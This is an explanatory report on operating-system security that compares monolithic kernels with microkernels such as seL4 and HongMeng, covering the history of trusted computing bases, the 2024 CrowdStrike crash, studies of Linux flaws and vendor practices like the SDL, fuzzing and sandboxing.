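Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie started Unix at Bell Labs in 1969, after the company left the Multics project. They borrowed many ideas from Multics but not its rings of privilege. Karger and Schell blame the belief, which spread with minicomputers and personal computers, that security mattered less on small or single-user machines.

Traditional Unix has ordinary users and one administrator, called root. When an ordinary user's program opens a file, the kernel checks the file's permissions, but it skips this check for programs running as root. Such a program can also replace the kernel, so nothing limits what it can do. Every program that runs as root therefore belongs to the TCB, even though the processor runs it in user mode.

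Ordinary users sometimes need some of root's powers. To change a password, for example, a user has to alter a file that holds everyone's passwords and that only root may write to. Ritchie's solution was the setuid bit, a mark on a program file that makes the program run with the powers of the file's owner. The password program belongs to root and carries this mark, so it can write to the password file no matter who runs it. Its author has to make sure that it changes only the right line.

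This keeps the kernel simple, since it needs no code for handling passwords. But the program gets all of root's powers for a job that needs very few of them, and whoever starts it, possibly an attacker, controls its input. Sudo, a setuid program that lets chosen users run commands as root, contained a memory error from 2011 until the security company Qualys reported it in January 2021. Any user with an account on the machine could exploit it to become root, even without permission to use sudo.

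When a Unix login service is written as one program, all of it runs as root and must therefore be trusted. The MIT group had found that less than a tenth of the Multics login service needed to be trusted.

### Drivers and the growth of Linux

Unix kernels are traditionally monolithic, with drivers running in privileged mode, so support for each new device adds trusted code. The first version of Linux, which Linus Torvalds released in September 1991, had about 10,000 lines of code and was written for one kind of personal computer.

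| Date | Lines in the Linux source | What the count includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 1991 | about 10,000 | all lines |
| October 2008 | 6.4 million | code only |
| Mid-2015 | 20 million | all lines |
| 2018 | about 26 million | all lines |
| Early 2025 | 40 million | all lines |
| June 2026 | 43.2 million | all lines |
| June 2026 | 32.4 million | code only |

The 2008 figure comes from *Kernel Log* (Webster, 2008), and the 2015 and 2025 figures come from *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* (Leemhuis). Webster and Leemhuis both found that drivers made up more than half of the code. The blogger sk made the newest count by running four counting programs on a test version of Linux 7.2 (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*). The source had grown by about 563,000 lines since version 7.1, although the developers had recently begun removing support for obsolete hardware.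 The driver for AMD's graphics chips has about 6.35 million lines, roughly as many as the whole kernel had in 2008. Some of these lines are automatically generated lists of the chips' registers, which are much easier to check than ordinary code.

No machine runs all of this code. Linux loads most drivers only when it finds the matching hardware, so the TCB of a particular computer is much smaller than the source tree. Even a machine that used only a tenth of the code would trust more than 3 million lines, some 300 times as many as seL4 has. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Microkernel Goes General*, a paper on a Huawei microkernel, that modules such as drivers and file systems make up about 80 percent of Linux. They attribute to these modules 90 percent of the roughly 1,000 Linux vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE catalogue over four years.

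Windows is harder to measure because its source is not public. The often-quoted figure of 60 to 65 million lines traces back to an answer on Quora, where anyone can answer questions, so it deserves little weight. Vincent Maraia, who worked on Microsoft's software builds, gave better-informed figures in a 2005 book: 4 to 5 million lines for the first Windows NT (1993), 11 to 12 million for NT 4.0 (1996), and about 50 million for Windows Server 2003. These totals cover the whole product, including many programs that run in user mode, so they are not comparable with the counts for the Linux kernel.

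Comparisons across decades are harder still. Karger and Schell based their claim that SELinux had outgrown Multics on a comparison of the 1973 Multics supervisor, at 628 kilobytes, with the SELinux module and its example policy, at 1,767 kilobytes. They called these numbers "quite inexact". Readers raised further objections in LWN's *Comments on "Multics security, thirty years later"* (2002). One asked whether sizes in bytes mean much when the two machines used different instructions. Another pointed out that a Multics byte had nine bits, which would make the supervisor about 706 kilobytes in modern units. A former Multics programmer objected that the supervisor was only ring 0, and that rings 1 and 2 also held a huge amount of code.

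The last objection matters most, because ring 0 held only 61 percent of the trusted lines in Wells's 1977 count. If the same share applied in 1973, the trusted part of Multics came to about 1,160 kilobytes, and SELinux with its policy was about one and a half times as large. But the comparison leaves out the rest of Linux. The numbers support Karger and Schell's warning about complexity, but they don't establish a precise ratio.

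### Windows NT moves its graphics into the kernel

Windows NT had a component called a microkernel, which handled interrupts, scheduling and synchronisation, but NT was never a microkernel system in the sense of this report's first section. According to Microsoft's *MS Windows NT Kernel-mode User and GDI White Paper*, the memory manager, file systems, network protocols and network server all ran in kernel mode from the first release, for speed. These parts used one another only through defined interfaces, but the hardware did not enforce those boundaries, so a faulty file system could overwrite the memory manager.

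NT kept some services outside the kernel. Its designers had planned several equal environments, including Windows, OS/2 and POSIX (a standard based on Unix), each provided by its own user-mode server. Because this duplicated a lot of work, they made the Windows server, called Win32, a privileged program that all the others relied on. Win32 also managed the windows and drew the graphics.

Before NT 4.0, an application had to pass each drawing request to another process. Microsoft had sped this up by letting the two processes share memory and by sending drawing commands in batches, but with hundreds of requests a second the delays still added up. In NT 4.0 the company moved the window manager, the graphics library and the whole of each graphics driver into the kernel. *Performance and Memory*, part of the NT 4.0 documentation, reports that on a 90 MHz Pentium the time to reach the graphics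 library fell from at least 70 microseconds to between 4 and 5, and PowerPoint ran 15 to 20 percent faster. The change also saved between 256 kilobytes and 1 megabyte of memory, a noticeable amount in 1996.

Microsoft argued that moving the graphics code into the kernel did not make NT less reliable, since NT already shut down whenever the Win32 server crashed. That argument is reasonable for accidental crashes but does not address attacks. Before the move, an attacker who exploited a bug in the graphics code gained control of an important user-mode program, but the kernel still restricted that program's access to the rest of the machine. After the move, the same bug gave the attacker control of the kernel itself. Microsoft acknowledged that graphics code could now write to the memory of other kernel components.

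The size of the TCB hardly changed, however. The Win32 server handled what users typed and saw, so the system's security already depended on it. But the trusted code now had more privilege, so one bug in it could do more harm. Microsoft has since moved one complicated job, parsing font files, out of the kernel, according to its *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024).

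### The C2 rating

Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating under the Orange Book in June 1995, after an evaluation that had begun in 1992. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* lists the most important requirements:

- The owner of a file or other resource can control who uses it.
- The system prevents one program from reading data that another has left behind in memory or on disk.
- Each user logs in individually.
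- Administrators can keep and inspect a record of security-related events.

These are all security features. The Orange Book required a minimal TCB only from B3 upward. Below that level, evaluators could count the kernel, the Win32 server and everything else as trusted, check that the features worked as documented, and award the rating. Microsoft could therefore say that moving the graphics code would not affect the evaluation, except by making the system easier to document.

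Microsoft advertised that some of NT's functions, such as identifying users, met the requirements for the higher class B2. But the B classes also included requirements for the internal structure of the whole TCB, which NT could not satisfy through individual functions alone. The 1995 listing covered NT only as a standalone machine, because its networking was still being evaluated.

### Old programs

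Each new version of an operating system has to run programs written for the previous ones, or customers will not install it. Microsoft presented the NT 4.0 change as safe partly because the interfaces that programs used stayed the same. Once enough programs rely on an interface, developers have to keep it and the code that implements it. Much of the obsolete code that Wells wanted to remove from Multics had been kept for this reason.

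Programs also come to depend on behaviour that nobody promised. Chen and colleagues cite Hyrum's law, the observation that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on everything it visibly does. They found an application that worked only if the kernel reported events in a particular order, which even Linux does not keep consistent between versions. A developer who wants to simplify a kernel therefore cannot tell from its documentation which parts are safe to change.

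Karger and Schell describe how Multics avoided one version of this problem. Honeywell shipped the Multics mandatory access controls to every customer, so application developers had to make their programs work with them. Other vendors sold such controls as an optional extra. Many developers did not know the option existed, and their programs often failed when a customer turned it on.

### Code from other companies

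Much of the code in a Windows kernel comes from companies other than Microsoft. Hardware manufacturers write drivers, and so do the makers of security products. Microsoft explains that security products use kernel drivers because these can observe every program and file on the machine and can start before most malware does. They may also handle heavy network traffic faster, and even an attacker with administrator rights finds them hard to disable. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* says that before Windows Vista, almost all security products consisted of several complex kernel drivers, which did dangerous things such as intercepting the kernel's own system calls.

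Installing a security product that includes a driver adds that driver to the computer's TCB. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to one such product, CrowdStrike's Falcon, crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. Falcon's driver contains an interpreter that compares activity on the machine with patterns of suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike sends out new patterns as data files so it can react to new attacks without changing the driver. In February 2024 it introduced a type of pattern for detecting misuse of the channels through which programs communicate. The definition of this type had 21 fields, but the driver supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

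Nobody noticed the missing value for five months, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never tried to read that value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases used the same wildcard. On 19 July the company sent out a pattern without a wildcard in the 21st field. The program that checked patterns before release was written for a driver that supplied 21 values, so it approved the file. The interpreter then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached an invalid memory address and crashed. Because the interpreter ran in the kernel, Windows crashed too. The driver loads early when the computer starts, so many machines crashed again on every restart until someone repaired them by hand.

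Falcon's driver had passed Microsoft's certification tests, which used the data files available at the time. The file that caused the crash came later and counted as configuration data, so it did not need certification. But a trusted interpreter depends on its input, so under the National Research Council's rule the input is also part of the TCB. The new file therefore changed the TCB of 8.5 million machines that day without changing the code of Windows or the driver.

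The incident was a failure of availability and involved no attacker. CrowdStrike reports that independent reviewers confirmed the fault did not allow arbitrary memory writes. Still, much of the code involved did not need to be in the kernel. Microsoft points out that a security product can keep a small sensor in the kernel to collect data and block threats, and interpret its data files in user mode. With that design, the same bug would have crashed one program, which Windows could have restarted. Microsoft has promised to make this design easier for vendors.

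### Were small kernels too slow?

The main technical argument for monolithic kernels is speed. When a program reads a file under Linux, the processor switches into privileged mode once, and the file system then calls the disk driver like any other function. Under a microkernel, the program sends a message to a file server, which sends another to a driver, and the replies return the same way. At each step the processor switches to a different program's memory, which takes time and makes its caches less useful.

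Mach, a microkernel that Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1980s, became notorious for being slow. IBM built Workplace OS on Mach to run OS/2, Unix and other operating systems side by side, but gave up the project in 1996. The project also had other problems, so its failure is weak evidence against microkernels in general.

In January 1992, Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor in Amsterdam who had written a small teaching system called MINIX, started a famous argument in an online discussion group by calling Linux obsolete because it was monolithic. He wrote that performance had been the only real argument for monolithic kernels, and that it had been refuted by published measurements of the Mach microkernel. Mach later turned out to be a poor example of microkernel performance. Torvalds agreed that microkernels were better in theory, but replied that MINIX did not work well in practice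 and that Linux was available.

Microsoft made the same case against microkernels in its white paper a few years later, calling them too slow to be commercially practical. QNX, a commercial microkernel, had been on sale since the 1980s, but mainly for industrial equipment. Microsoft also doubted the benefits. If a bug crashes the file system in a microkernel system, the kernel keeps running, but the user can no longer reach any files. Microsoft questioned whether this was any different in practice from a complete crash.

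By then, Jochen Liedtke, a German computer scientist, had shown that much of the slowness came from Mach's design. In 1993 he reported that his L3 kernel sent short messages about twenty times faster than Mach on the same processor, because he had designed the whole kernel around that operation. His next kernel was L4, the ancestor of seL4. In 1997 a group including Liedtke found that Linux lost about 5 percent of its maximum throughput when it ran on L4, and five to seven times as much on a version of Mach. The experiment measured only speed. All of Linux ran as one large user-mode program, so applications still had to trust all of it.

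In *Why Change the Kernel When You Have seL4?*, Heiser (2025) estimates how much performance a system like Linux would lose if it were split into isolated parts. The estimate starts from Chen and colleagues' finding that programs on a busy phone make 61,000 system calls a second.

- Assume that each call needs two round trips between isolated programs, at about 1,000 processor cycles each. That makes 2 × 61,000 × 1,000 = 122 million cycles a second.
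- A core running at 3 GHz has 3 billion cycles a second, so the switching takes about 4 percent of one core.
- On a processor with four cores, this is 1 percent of the total capacity.
- If Linux would have kept the processor 25 percent busy, the extra 1 percent is a relative increase of 4 percent.

The result depends on having a fast microkernel. A round trip takes 8,157 cycles on Google's Zircon but only 986 on seL4, where the hardware alone requires 790. With Zircon's figure, the same calculation gives an overhead of about 33 percent. The assumption of two round trips per call, however, looks cautious. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 41,000 messages a second on phones with all services isolated, a third of the 122,000 round trips that Heiser allows for.

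Heiser's estimate leaves out other overheads of splitting a system, such as duplicate records and less effective caches. To test whether the overhead is acceptable in practice, his group measured network traffic on LionsOS, a system for embedded devices that it built on seL4. Handling one packet takes 15 switches between programs on LionsOS and 2 on Linux. Heiser calculates that the extra switches should use up to 17 percent of a core on a full gigabit connection. Yet in the measurements, Linux used 1.8 to 3.5 times as many cycles per byte as LionsOS, depending on the load. Heiser attributes this to LionsOS executing much less code. Its shared network system has under 1,000 lines, compared with about a million for Linux's. But LionsOS can be this simple because it has a fixed set of programs and does not do everything that Linux does.

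### What compatibility cost HongMeng

Huawei's HongMeng is better evidence about general-purpose systems, because it runs ordinary phone applications. By 2024 the company had installed it on tens of millions of phones, cars and routers. Its core has 90,000 lines of code, about nine times as many as seL4, and its separate services total more than a million.

Most of the compromises that Chen and colleagues describe came from compatibility with Linux. Phone applications are distributed as compiled programs that make Linux system calls, so HongMeng has a translation layer that passes these calls to the right services. The layer also keeps a central record of all the files a program has open, which some calls need. Huawei put this layer inside the trusted core without isolation to make it faster, so a compromised translation layer can read and change any memory on the device. Despite this placement,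 "fork", the call that duplicates a running program, takes about four times as long as on Linux.

Drivers were a bigger obstacle. A router needs fewer than 20, but a phone or car needs more than 700, and Huawei estimated that rewriting them would take over 5,000 person-years. Huawei instead runs the Linux drivers unmodified, inside a user-mode container built from Linux's own code. This keeps a large amount of unverified code in the product but outside the kernel. Where the container was too slow, as with a phone's flash storage, Huawei wrote a second driver to handle only the time-critical work.

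Some operations stayed slow even with fast messaging. With all services isolated, the file system and the memory manager each kept records of the same cached file data and had to keep those records consistent. Fetching a missing page of a file took 7,092 cycles, compared with 3,432 on Linux. On phones, Huawei therefore merged the two services, which cut the time to 3,785 cycles. It also moved the merged service and several others into the kernel's address space, where hardware features keep them apart with less overhead than full isolation.

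With these changes, applications start 17 percent faster than on the version of Linux that Huawei had tuned for its earlier phones. Some of the improvement comes from better scheduling, which has little to do with microkernels. But the result shows that a phone based on a microkernel need not be slow, at least if its designers give up some isolation.

The compromises make HongMeng's trusted part larger than its 90,000-line core. The memory manager can read every application's memory. On phones it shares a compartment with the file system, so an attacker who took over the file system could read that memory too. In cars, where safety matters more and the manufacturer chooses most of the software, Huawei runs all the services in user mode and leaves out the Linux translation layer.

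HongMeng also partly answers Microsoft's question about the crashed file system. In the secure area of a phone, it can restart a failed driver within a few hundred milliseconds, whereas a monolithic kernel would have to restart the whole system. This works because those drivers keep no state. Chen and colleagues leave the recovery of services that do, such as file systems, to future work.

Chen and colleagues found that Huawei could not sustain complete formal verification, which a small kernel is supposed to make possible, because the code and its functions grew too quickly. They instead specify the design of the critical components formally and use automated tools to check for particular errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

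## Do smaller trusted cores stop real attacks?

For decades the case for small kernels rested on principle and on estimates of faults per line. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) made what they believed was the first count of how many known flaws a small kernel would have made harmless. They worked out what critical Linux flaws would each let an attacker do on a system built around seL4. They concluded that this design would have eliminated 40 percent of the flaws and made nearly all the others less harmful. The system did not exist, so these figures rest on their judgement rather than an experiment.

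### Scoring 115 flaws on an imagined system

The study covers every Linux kernel flaw in the CVE catalogue that had a critical rating, meaning 9 or above on a scale of 0 to 10, by late 2017. The rating reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit, whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component, and how badly the flaw harms confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The imagined system does everything Linux does, but splits the work among isolated user-mode programs, each with only the privileges it needs. It runs a hypothetical application that performs a security-critical task and needs a network connection, stored files and a display. The application's TCB therefore consists of seL4 and the programs that provide those services. For each flaw, the researchers asked whether an attacker could read the application's data, alter it or stop the application from working. If the catalogue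 said a flaw might let attackers run their own code, the researchers assumed it would.

Two authors scored each flaw independently, and the third resolved their disagreements. Three entries contained too little information to score. The results for the other 112 follow.

| Result on the imagined system | Flaws | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The application does not depend on the faulty component | 33 | 29% |
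| seL4's proof rules out the flaw | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker can only stop a service | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can breach confidentiality or integrity, but does not control the whole system | 43 | 38% |
| The attacker still controls the whole system | 5 | 4% |

CVE-2015-4001, a flaw in a Linux driver for wireless devices that behave like USB devices, shows how isolation alone can protect the application. A subtraction in the driver can give a negative result, which the code treats as a very large length, so it copies too much network data into a small area of memory. An attacker can send a specially made packet to crash Linux or possibly run code inside the kernel. On the imagined system, the driver is a separate program that can communicate with the Wi-Fi service and the applications that use the device, but little else. The security-critical application doesn't use the driver, so it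 is unaffected.

Isolation would not have helped with CVE-2014-9803. On some Nexus devices, Linux mishandled memory pages that programs may execute but not read, and a malicious application could exploit this to gain kernel privileges. Every kernel has to manage memory pages, so an unverified microkernel could contain the same mistake, but seL4's proof excludes it.

CVE-2015-8961 is a vulnerability in ext4, a Linux file system, that can expose every file on the machine or crash the kernel. On the imagined system, an attacker who exploited it would take over the file server but not the kernel. If the application encrypted its files with a key that the file server could not reach, the attacker could crash the server but not read the files.

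Most of the 43 flaws in the fourth row let an attacker control the graphics processor, according to microkerneldude. The attacker could then change what appears on the screen and, for example, trick the user into typing a password into a fake prompt.

The touchscreen driver flaw CVE-2017-0563 would defeat even seL4. The driver needs access to a bus, a set of wires that several of the phone's chips share. An attacker who controls the driver could use that bus to overwrite the phone's firmware or its bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, because neither was digitally signed. The attacker's code would then run before seL4 does, which would break the assumptions of seL4's proof.

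### What the application needs and trusts

The choice of application affects these results as much as the choice of kernel. The 33 flaws in the first row are harmless only to applications that don't use the faulty components. A program that communicated with the wireless USB device would still be at risk from the first example. Of the 112 flaws, 62 are in services that the imagined application uses, where isolation can limit the damage but not prevent it.

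A different application could also make the microkernel look better. If most of the 43 flaws involve the graphics processor, an application without a display would presumably avoid at least 22 of them, raising the share of eliminated flaws from 40 percent to about 60 percent. Biggs and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a trustworthy display was a cautious choice.

They were less cautious in assuming that the application has no bugs and trusts the system's services as little as possible. Hohmuth and colleagues had recommended such distrust in 2004, in *Reducing TCB Size by Using Untrusted Components*. In their design, a small trusted wrapper protects data before passing it to an untrusted file system or network, so those services can stay outside the TCB. Wells had suggested the same for the Multics backup programs. Hohmuth and colleagues also argued that virtual machine monitors needed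 a secure way for isolated programs to exchange messages, because a secure application could not easily use untrusted services without one.

Few existing applications are written so carefully. On Linux, guarding against the file system would gain them little, because the file system runs in the same kernel that protects their memory. Biggs and colleagues concede that they describe the best case, but say they wanted to know how much security a microkernel makes possible. That answer is reasonable for someone designing a new system, but when old applications are moved to a microkernel, some of the 19 flaws in the third row would also expose data.

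The study's most quoted result, that 96 percent of the flaws would no longer be critical, is less well supported than the 40 percent figure. It rests on the fact that the attacker would not control the whole machine, rather than on recalculated ratings. In eight of the 43 cases in the fourth row, the attacker could still breach the application's confidentiality, integrity and availability, which might be about as bad for the data's owner as a critical flaw.

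### Problems with the scores and the sample

Heiser leads the group that built seL4, and the other two authors were undergraduates working with him, so nobody independent checked the scores. Some scores are doubtful. The paper's text describes the ext4 flaw as a loss of availability only, but its results table lists it as a breach of all three properties. A reader of Heiser's blog asked why another USB flaw, CVE-2016-7912, counted as a breach of confidentiality when the wireless USB flaw counted as eliminated. Heiser replied that the details were hard to reconstruct after more than five years, but that he had a spreadsheet he could upload. Changing one or two scores would barely affect the totals, but the paper does not report how often the two scorers disagreed, so readers cannot tell how many other cases were close.

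The paper gives a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points, which is the usual margin for 112 independent cases. The real margin is probably wider because these cases are not independent. Of the 115 flaws, 74 date from 2016 or 2017. Twelve of the flaws in the fourth row have identical scores and nearly consecutive catalogue numbers, from CVE-2016-8424 to CVE-2016-8436, which suggests a batch of reports about the same piece of code.

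Flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network are also more likely to be rated critical. Biggs and colleagues answer that their application uses the network, so this bias makes the microkernel look worse than it should. For flaws with lower ratings, they say only that they see no reason to expect a radically different pattern. Data from Chen and colleagues offer a partial check. They counted roughly 1,000 Linux flaws and found 90 percent of them in modules that a microkernel would run outside the core. In the 2018 study, 12 of the 112 flaws, or 11 percent, were in functions that a microkernel has to keep. The two counts use different definitions, but in both, roughly a tenth of the flaws are in the core.

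The study's imagined system is a bigger problem than its sample, because it inherits the known flaws of Linux and has none of its own. A real system would need new code to pass messages and coordinate its services, and some of that code would be faulty. When a reader asked whether microkernels might open new routes of attack, Heiser did not see how they could, but accepted that keeping a system modular might be harder than designers expected. The paper rates the risk that proper isolation is infeasible as "low to medium", citing QNX and Minix as systems that achieve it.

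On phones, Huawei's HongMeng puts its file system in the same compartment as the memory manager, which suggests that the risk is higher there. A flaw like the one in ext4 could let an attacker on such a phone find the key to the application's encrypted files in memory. Biggs and colleagues considered the speed problem solved, but *safeL4* (2026), which proposes using a safe programming language to isolate a microkernel's components, says nobody has fundamentally solved it.

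No one appears to have repeated the study, and doing so has become harder. In February 2024 the Linux developers took over issuing CVE entries for their kernel, and they now issue about ten times as many as before. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,464 entries issued since then. The kernel team gives them no severity ratings, because severity depends on how people use the kernel. The US government's vulnerability database supplied ratings for only 58 percent of them, and those ratings had almost no connection with how quickly developers fixed a flaw. A new study would need another way to choose the flaws that matter.

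### From flaws to attacks

Biggs and colleagues conclude that monolithic design is "a root cause of the majority of compromises". Their data cannot support this, because they studied 115 flaws, not break-ins. They did not investigate whether anyone had used those flaws in an attack, or how often attackers get in by other means, such as stolen passwords.

Readers made a related objection in the comments on Slashdot's *Linux Study Argues Monolithic OS Design Leads To Critical Exploits*, with one arguing that the web browser is now a bigger danger than the kernel. A browser runs untrusted programs from the internet under the account that holds the user's files and passwords. An attacker who takes over the browser can read them without attacking the kernel. A microkernel prevents this only if somebody also divides the browser and the user's data into compartments.

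On his blog, Heiser called the use of Linux in security- or safety-critical systems "professional malpractice". One reader replied that no microkernel system offered all the server and firewall software that Linux runs. Heiser answered that anyone who needs full Linux compatibility has to accept Linux's vulnerabilities, but that a firewall needs only a small part of Linux. He added that microkernels were already normal in safety-critical equipment. His argument is convincing for a device with a few fixed functions, but less so for a general-purpose server, because the owner had no equivalent system to buy.

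### Where the faults are

The value of moving code out of the kernel depends on how many faults that code contains. In the best-known study of this, *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), Chou, Yang and colleagues ran twelve automatic checks on 21 versions of Linux. They wrote each check for a simple rule, such as "release every lock that you take", and found about 1,000 violations. To account for component size, they divided the violations of each rule by the number of places where a programmer could have broken it. For some rules, drivers had an error rate three to seven times that of the rest of the kernel.

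Chou and colleagues suggested two reasons. The people who write drivers often know the device better than the operating system, and drivers get less testing because few users own any particular device. Doebel pointed out in slides on *Faults in Linux* (2011) that other researchers often reduced the study to the claim that drivers are the one major source of operating-system bugs, and used that claim as the basis for a large body of work on isolating drivers.

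The claim only partly held for later versions of Linux. In *Faults in Linux 2.6*, Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014) rebuilt most of the checks and ran them on versions released between 2003 and 2011. Linux grew by 160 percent in that time, but faults grew by only 12.5 percent, so faults per line fell by 57 percent. The fault rate in drivers fell to the kernel's average, while file systems and processor-specific code had higher rates. Drivers still contained the most faults because they made up over half of the code.

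The number of faults matters more for isolation than the fault density. A microkernel confines faults in drivers and file systems even if that code is no worse than average, although some processor-specific code has to stay in the core. The falling fault density weakens estimates that assume a fixed number of faults per thousand lines, at least for the simple mistakes that such checks can find.

Many of these faults are also harmless. *Faults in Linux 3.x* (Pathak, 2018) continued the count to early 2015 and found 567 more. In 409 of them, the code used a pointer (the address of some data) before checking that it was valid. This can be dangerous, but the check may also have been unnecessary.

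Newer counts of Linux faults vary with how the faults were found. In *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers*, Ruohonen and Alami (2024) studied 936 cases between 2021 and 2024 in which a change to Linux broke something that had worked, and found the most in drivers. Networking, USB and file systems have the most crashes in *KGym* (2024), a collection of crashes triggered by an automatic testing program. *Taming System Complexity* (2025) uses bug reports, and its largest groups are drivers, file systems and ACPI, the code for power management and hardware configuration. Most of this code would run outside the core of a microkernel system.

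Removing code can also help without a microkernel. *MultiK* (2019) describes a way to give each application its own version of the Linux kernel, containing only the functions it needs. Of 72 known flaws in one version of Linux, 23 were in the kernel that the researchers compiled without loadable modules. The specialised kernels mitigated about 20 of these on average. The test used real kernels, so it avoids the main weakness of the 2018 study. But the specialised kernels are still monolithic, so an attacker who exploits a remaining flaw may gain control of the whole kernel.

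### Small systems with critical flaws

A system that is small and divided can still have critical flaws if nobody has proved it correct, and Heiser cites examples in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. Manufacturers use all three in equipment where failures are dangerous. In 2021, BlackBerry, which owns QNX, disclosed an error in the memory-allocation routine of older versions (CVE-2021-22156). When a program asked for a very large amount of memory, the size calculation could overflow, so the program received too little memory and might write past the end of it. An attacker might be able to use this to run code. In INTEGRITY, a web server set aside 60 bytes for part of an incoming request and copied that part without checking its length (CVE-2019-7714).

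Both faults were outside the microkernel, so a verified kernel would not have removed either one. The QNX routine belongs to a library that programs share, and the INTEGRITY fault was in a network service. Isolation should limit an attacker to what the faulty program is allowed to do, but an attack can still be serious if that program controls a medical device or a car's brakes.

Simple counts of flaws cannot show which design is safer. One Slashdot reader compared the catalogued flaws in QNX with those in the Linux kernel. Another objected that any popular kernel attracts more attacks, and that the 2018 study offered no microkernel with a comparable number of installations. Counts also depend on how researchers collect reports. In *Toward Understanding Operating System Defects*, Zuo, Li and Jiang (2026) started with 32,249 reports for Linux and 712 for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system,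 over about the same two years. The Linux reports came from a general bug tracker and the HarmonyOS reports from Huawei's official repositories and security disclosures, so the difference is weak evidence about the quality of the code.

People also attacked seL4 directly at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021, where DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited visitors to take over a drone that ran on it. According to Heiser, nobody compromised the seL4-based system. The challenge tested a complete machine, including hardware and configuration that the proofs do not cover. But Heiser does not report how many people tried or for how long, and as Anderson warns about tiger teams, a failed attack leaves a system's security unknown.

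The 2018 study applied the same flaws to both designs, but one of the systems was hypothetical. Catalogue counts compare real systems, but those systems face different attackers. The drone challenge had a real system and real attackers, but no Linux drone to compare it with. A better test would give equally skilled teams the same time to attack two products that do the same job. Huawei's phones would suit this test well because HongMeng runs the same applications as the company's earlier Linux phones. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

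## How do vendors secure systems too large to verify?

Huawei replaced the kernel in its phones, but Microsoft, Google and most other vendors have kept large kernels because customers want the features and old programs that depend on them. These vendors try to introduce fewer flaws into their trusted code, find more before release, fix the rest quickly, and limit what an attacker can do with any that remain, but they do not try to prove that the code is free of flaws. More recently, they have also put small isolating cores underneath some of their large systems.

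### Why vendors gave up on high assurance

Steven Lipner has worked on both approaches. He studied secure systems for the Air Force at MITRE, worked on Digital's VAX security kernel, and later created the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), Microsoft's rules for building secure software. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner recalls that the people who wrote the standard expected vendors to start at class C2, learn to use military labels at B1, and then do the real work at B2 and above. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had completed evaluations at B2 or above. Of the 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998 in Lipner's table, only 15 were at B2 or higher, including repeat evaluations of the same product. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix for personal computers, but gave it to a consulting company rather than continue to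 market it.

Commercial customers had no use for military labels, and even military users struggled with them. In a Navy experiment, an email system built on the labels proved almost unusable. Lipner adds that when independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". In 2014 the American evaluation scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

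This is good evidence against certifying features and paperwork, but much weaker evidence against small verified cores, because most of the evaluated products were large systems whose evaluators counted the whole kernel as trusted. The commercial argument is harder to answer, because a secure kernel protects people only if customers buy it, and governments were too small a market to change how vendors built their products.

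### The Security Development Lifecycle

In January 2002, after several worms spread through Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told the company's staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months to train developers and review code. In 2004 it made the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) mandatory for most of its products.

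Under the SDL, designers list who might attack each part of a product and how. Programmers avoid library functions that often cause errors, such as those that copy text without checking its length. Automated tools search the code for known kinds of mistakes, testers attack the product, and a security team reviews it before release. These steps don't require a small TCB or a formal specification, so a vendor can apply them to an existing system.

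Jeff Jones, a security specialist at Microsoft, counted 66 flaws that became public in Windows Vista's first year, 45 percent fewer than the 119 he counted for Windows XP. Microsoft had released XP before it adopted the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). But the number of known flaws depends on how many people look for them, and Vista also introduced new defences, so the comparison cannot show how much the SDL itself contributed to the drop.

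### Finding flaws and containing them

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. In 1990 Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin reported that random characters crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of the Unix utilities they tested. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and modify those to produce more inputs.

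Microsoft's SAGE records each condition that a program tests while reading a file, then calculates a new file that would make one of those tests come out differently. SAGE found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran it last, so its other tools had already missed those bugs. SAGE's success also suggests that a better tool would have found more.

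Exploit mitigations make a flaw harder to use. For example, the processor can block any attempt to run instructions from memory meant for data, and the operating system can load programs at unpredictable addresses so attackers don't know where to find the code they need. Attackers have learned to get around both, often by first using another flaw that reveals an address.

Some mitigations stop a particular attack completely. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes a flaw that could make an image decoder write past the end of a block of memory. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks with guard pages that no program may touch, so the decoder would have crashed before it could damage anything, but not every Android manufacturer uses this allocator. Google fixed the flaw before it reached a public release.

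Sandboxing runs risky code in a process with very few permissions. Since 2008, Google's Chrome browser has sandboxed the code that interprets web pages. Its designers looked at past flaws in other browsers and estimated that the sandbox would have contained about 70 percent of those that let attackers run their own code. Like the seL4 study of 2018, this estimate was a judgement about known flaws rather than an experiment. The sandbox also relies on the operating system's kernel, which the confined code can still attack through the system calls it needs.

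Vendors have to patch any flaw that these defences do not stop. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the worst flaw fixed that month let attackers run code remotely without the user doing anything. Patches protect only the devices that install them. Attackers can also compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then target everyone who has not updated.

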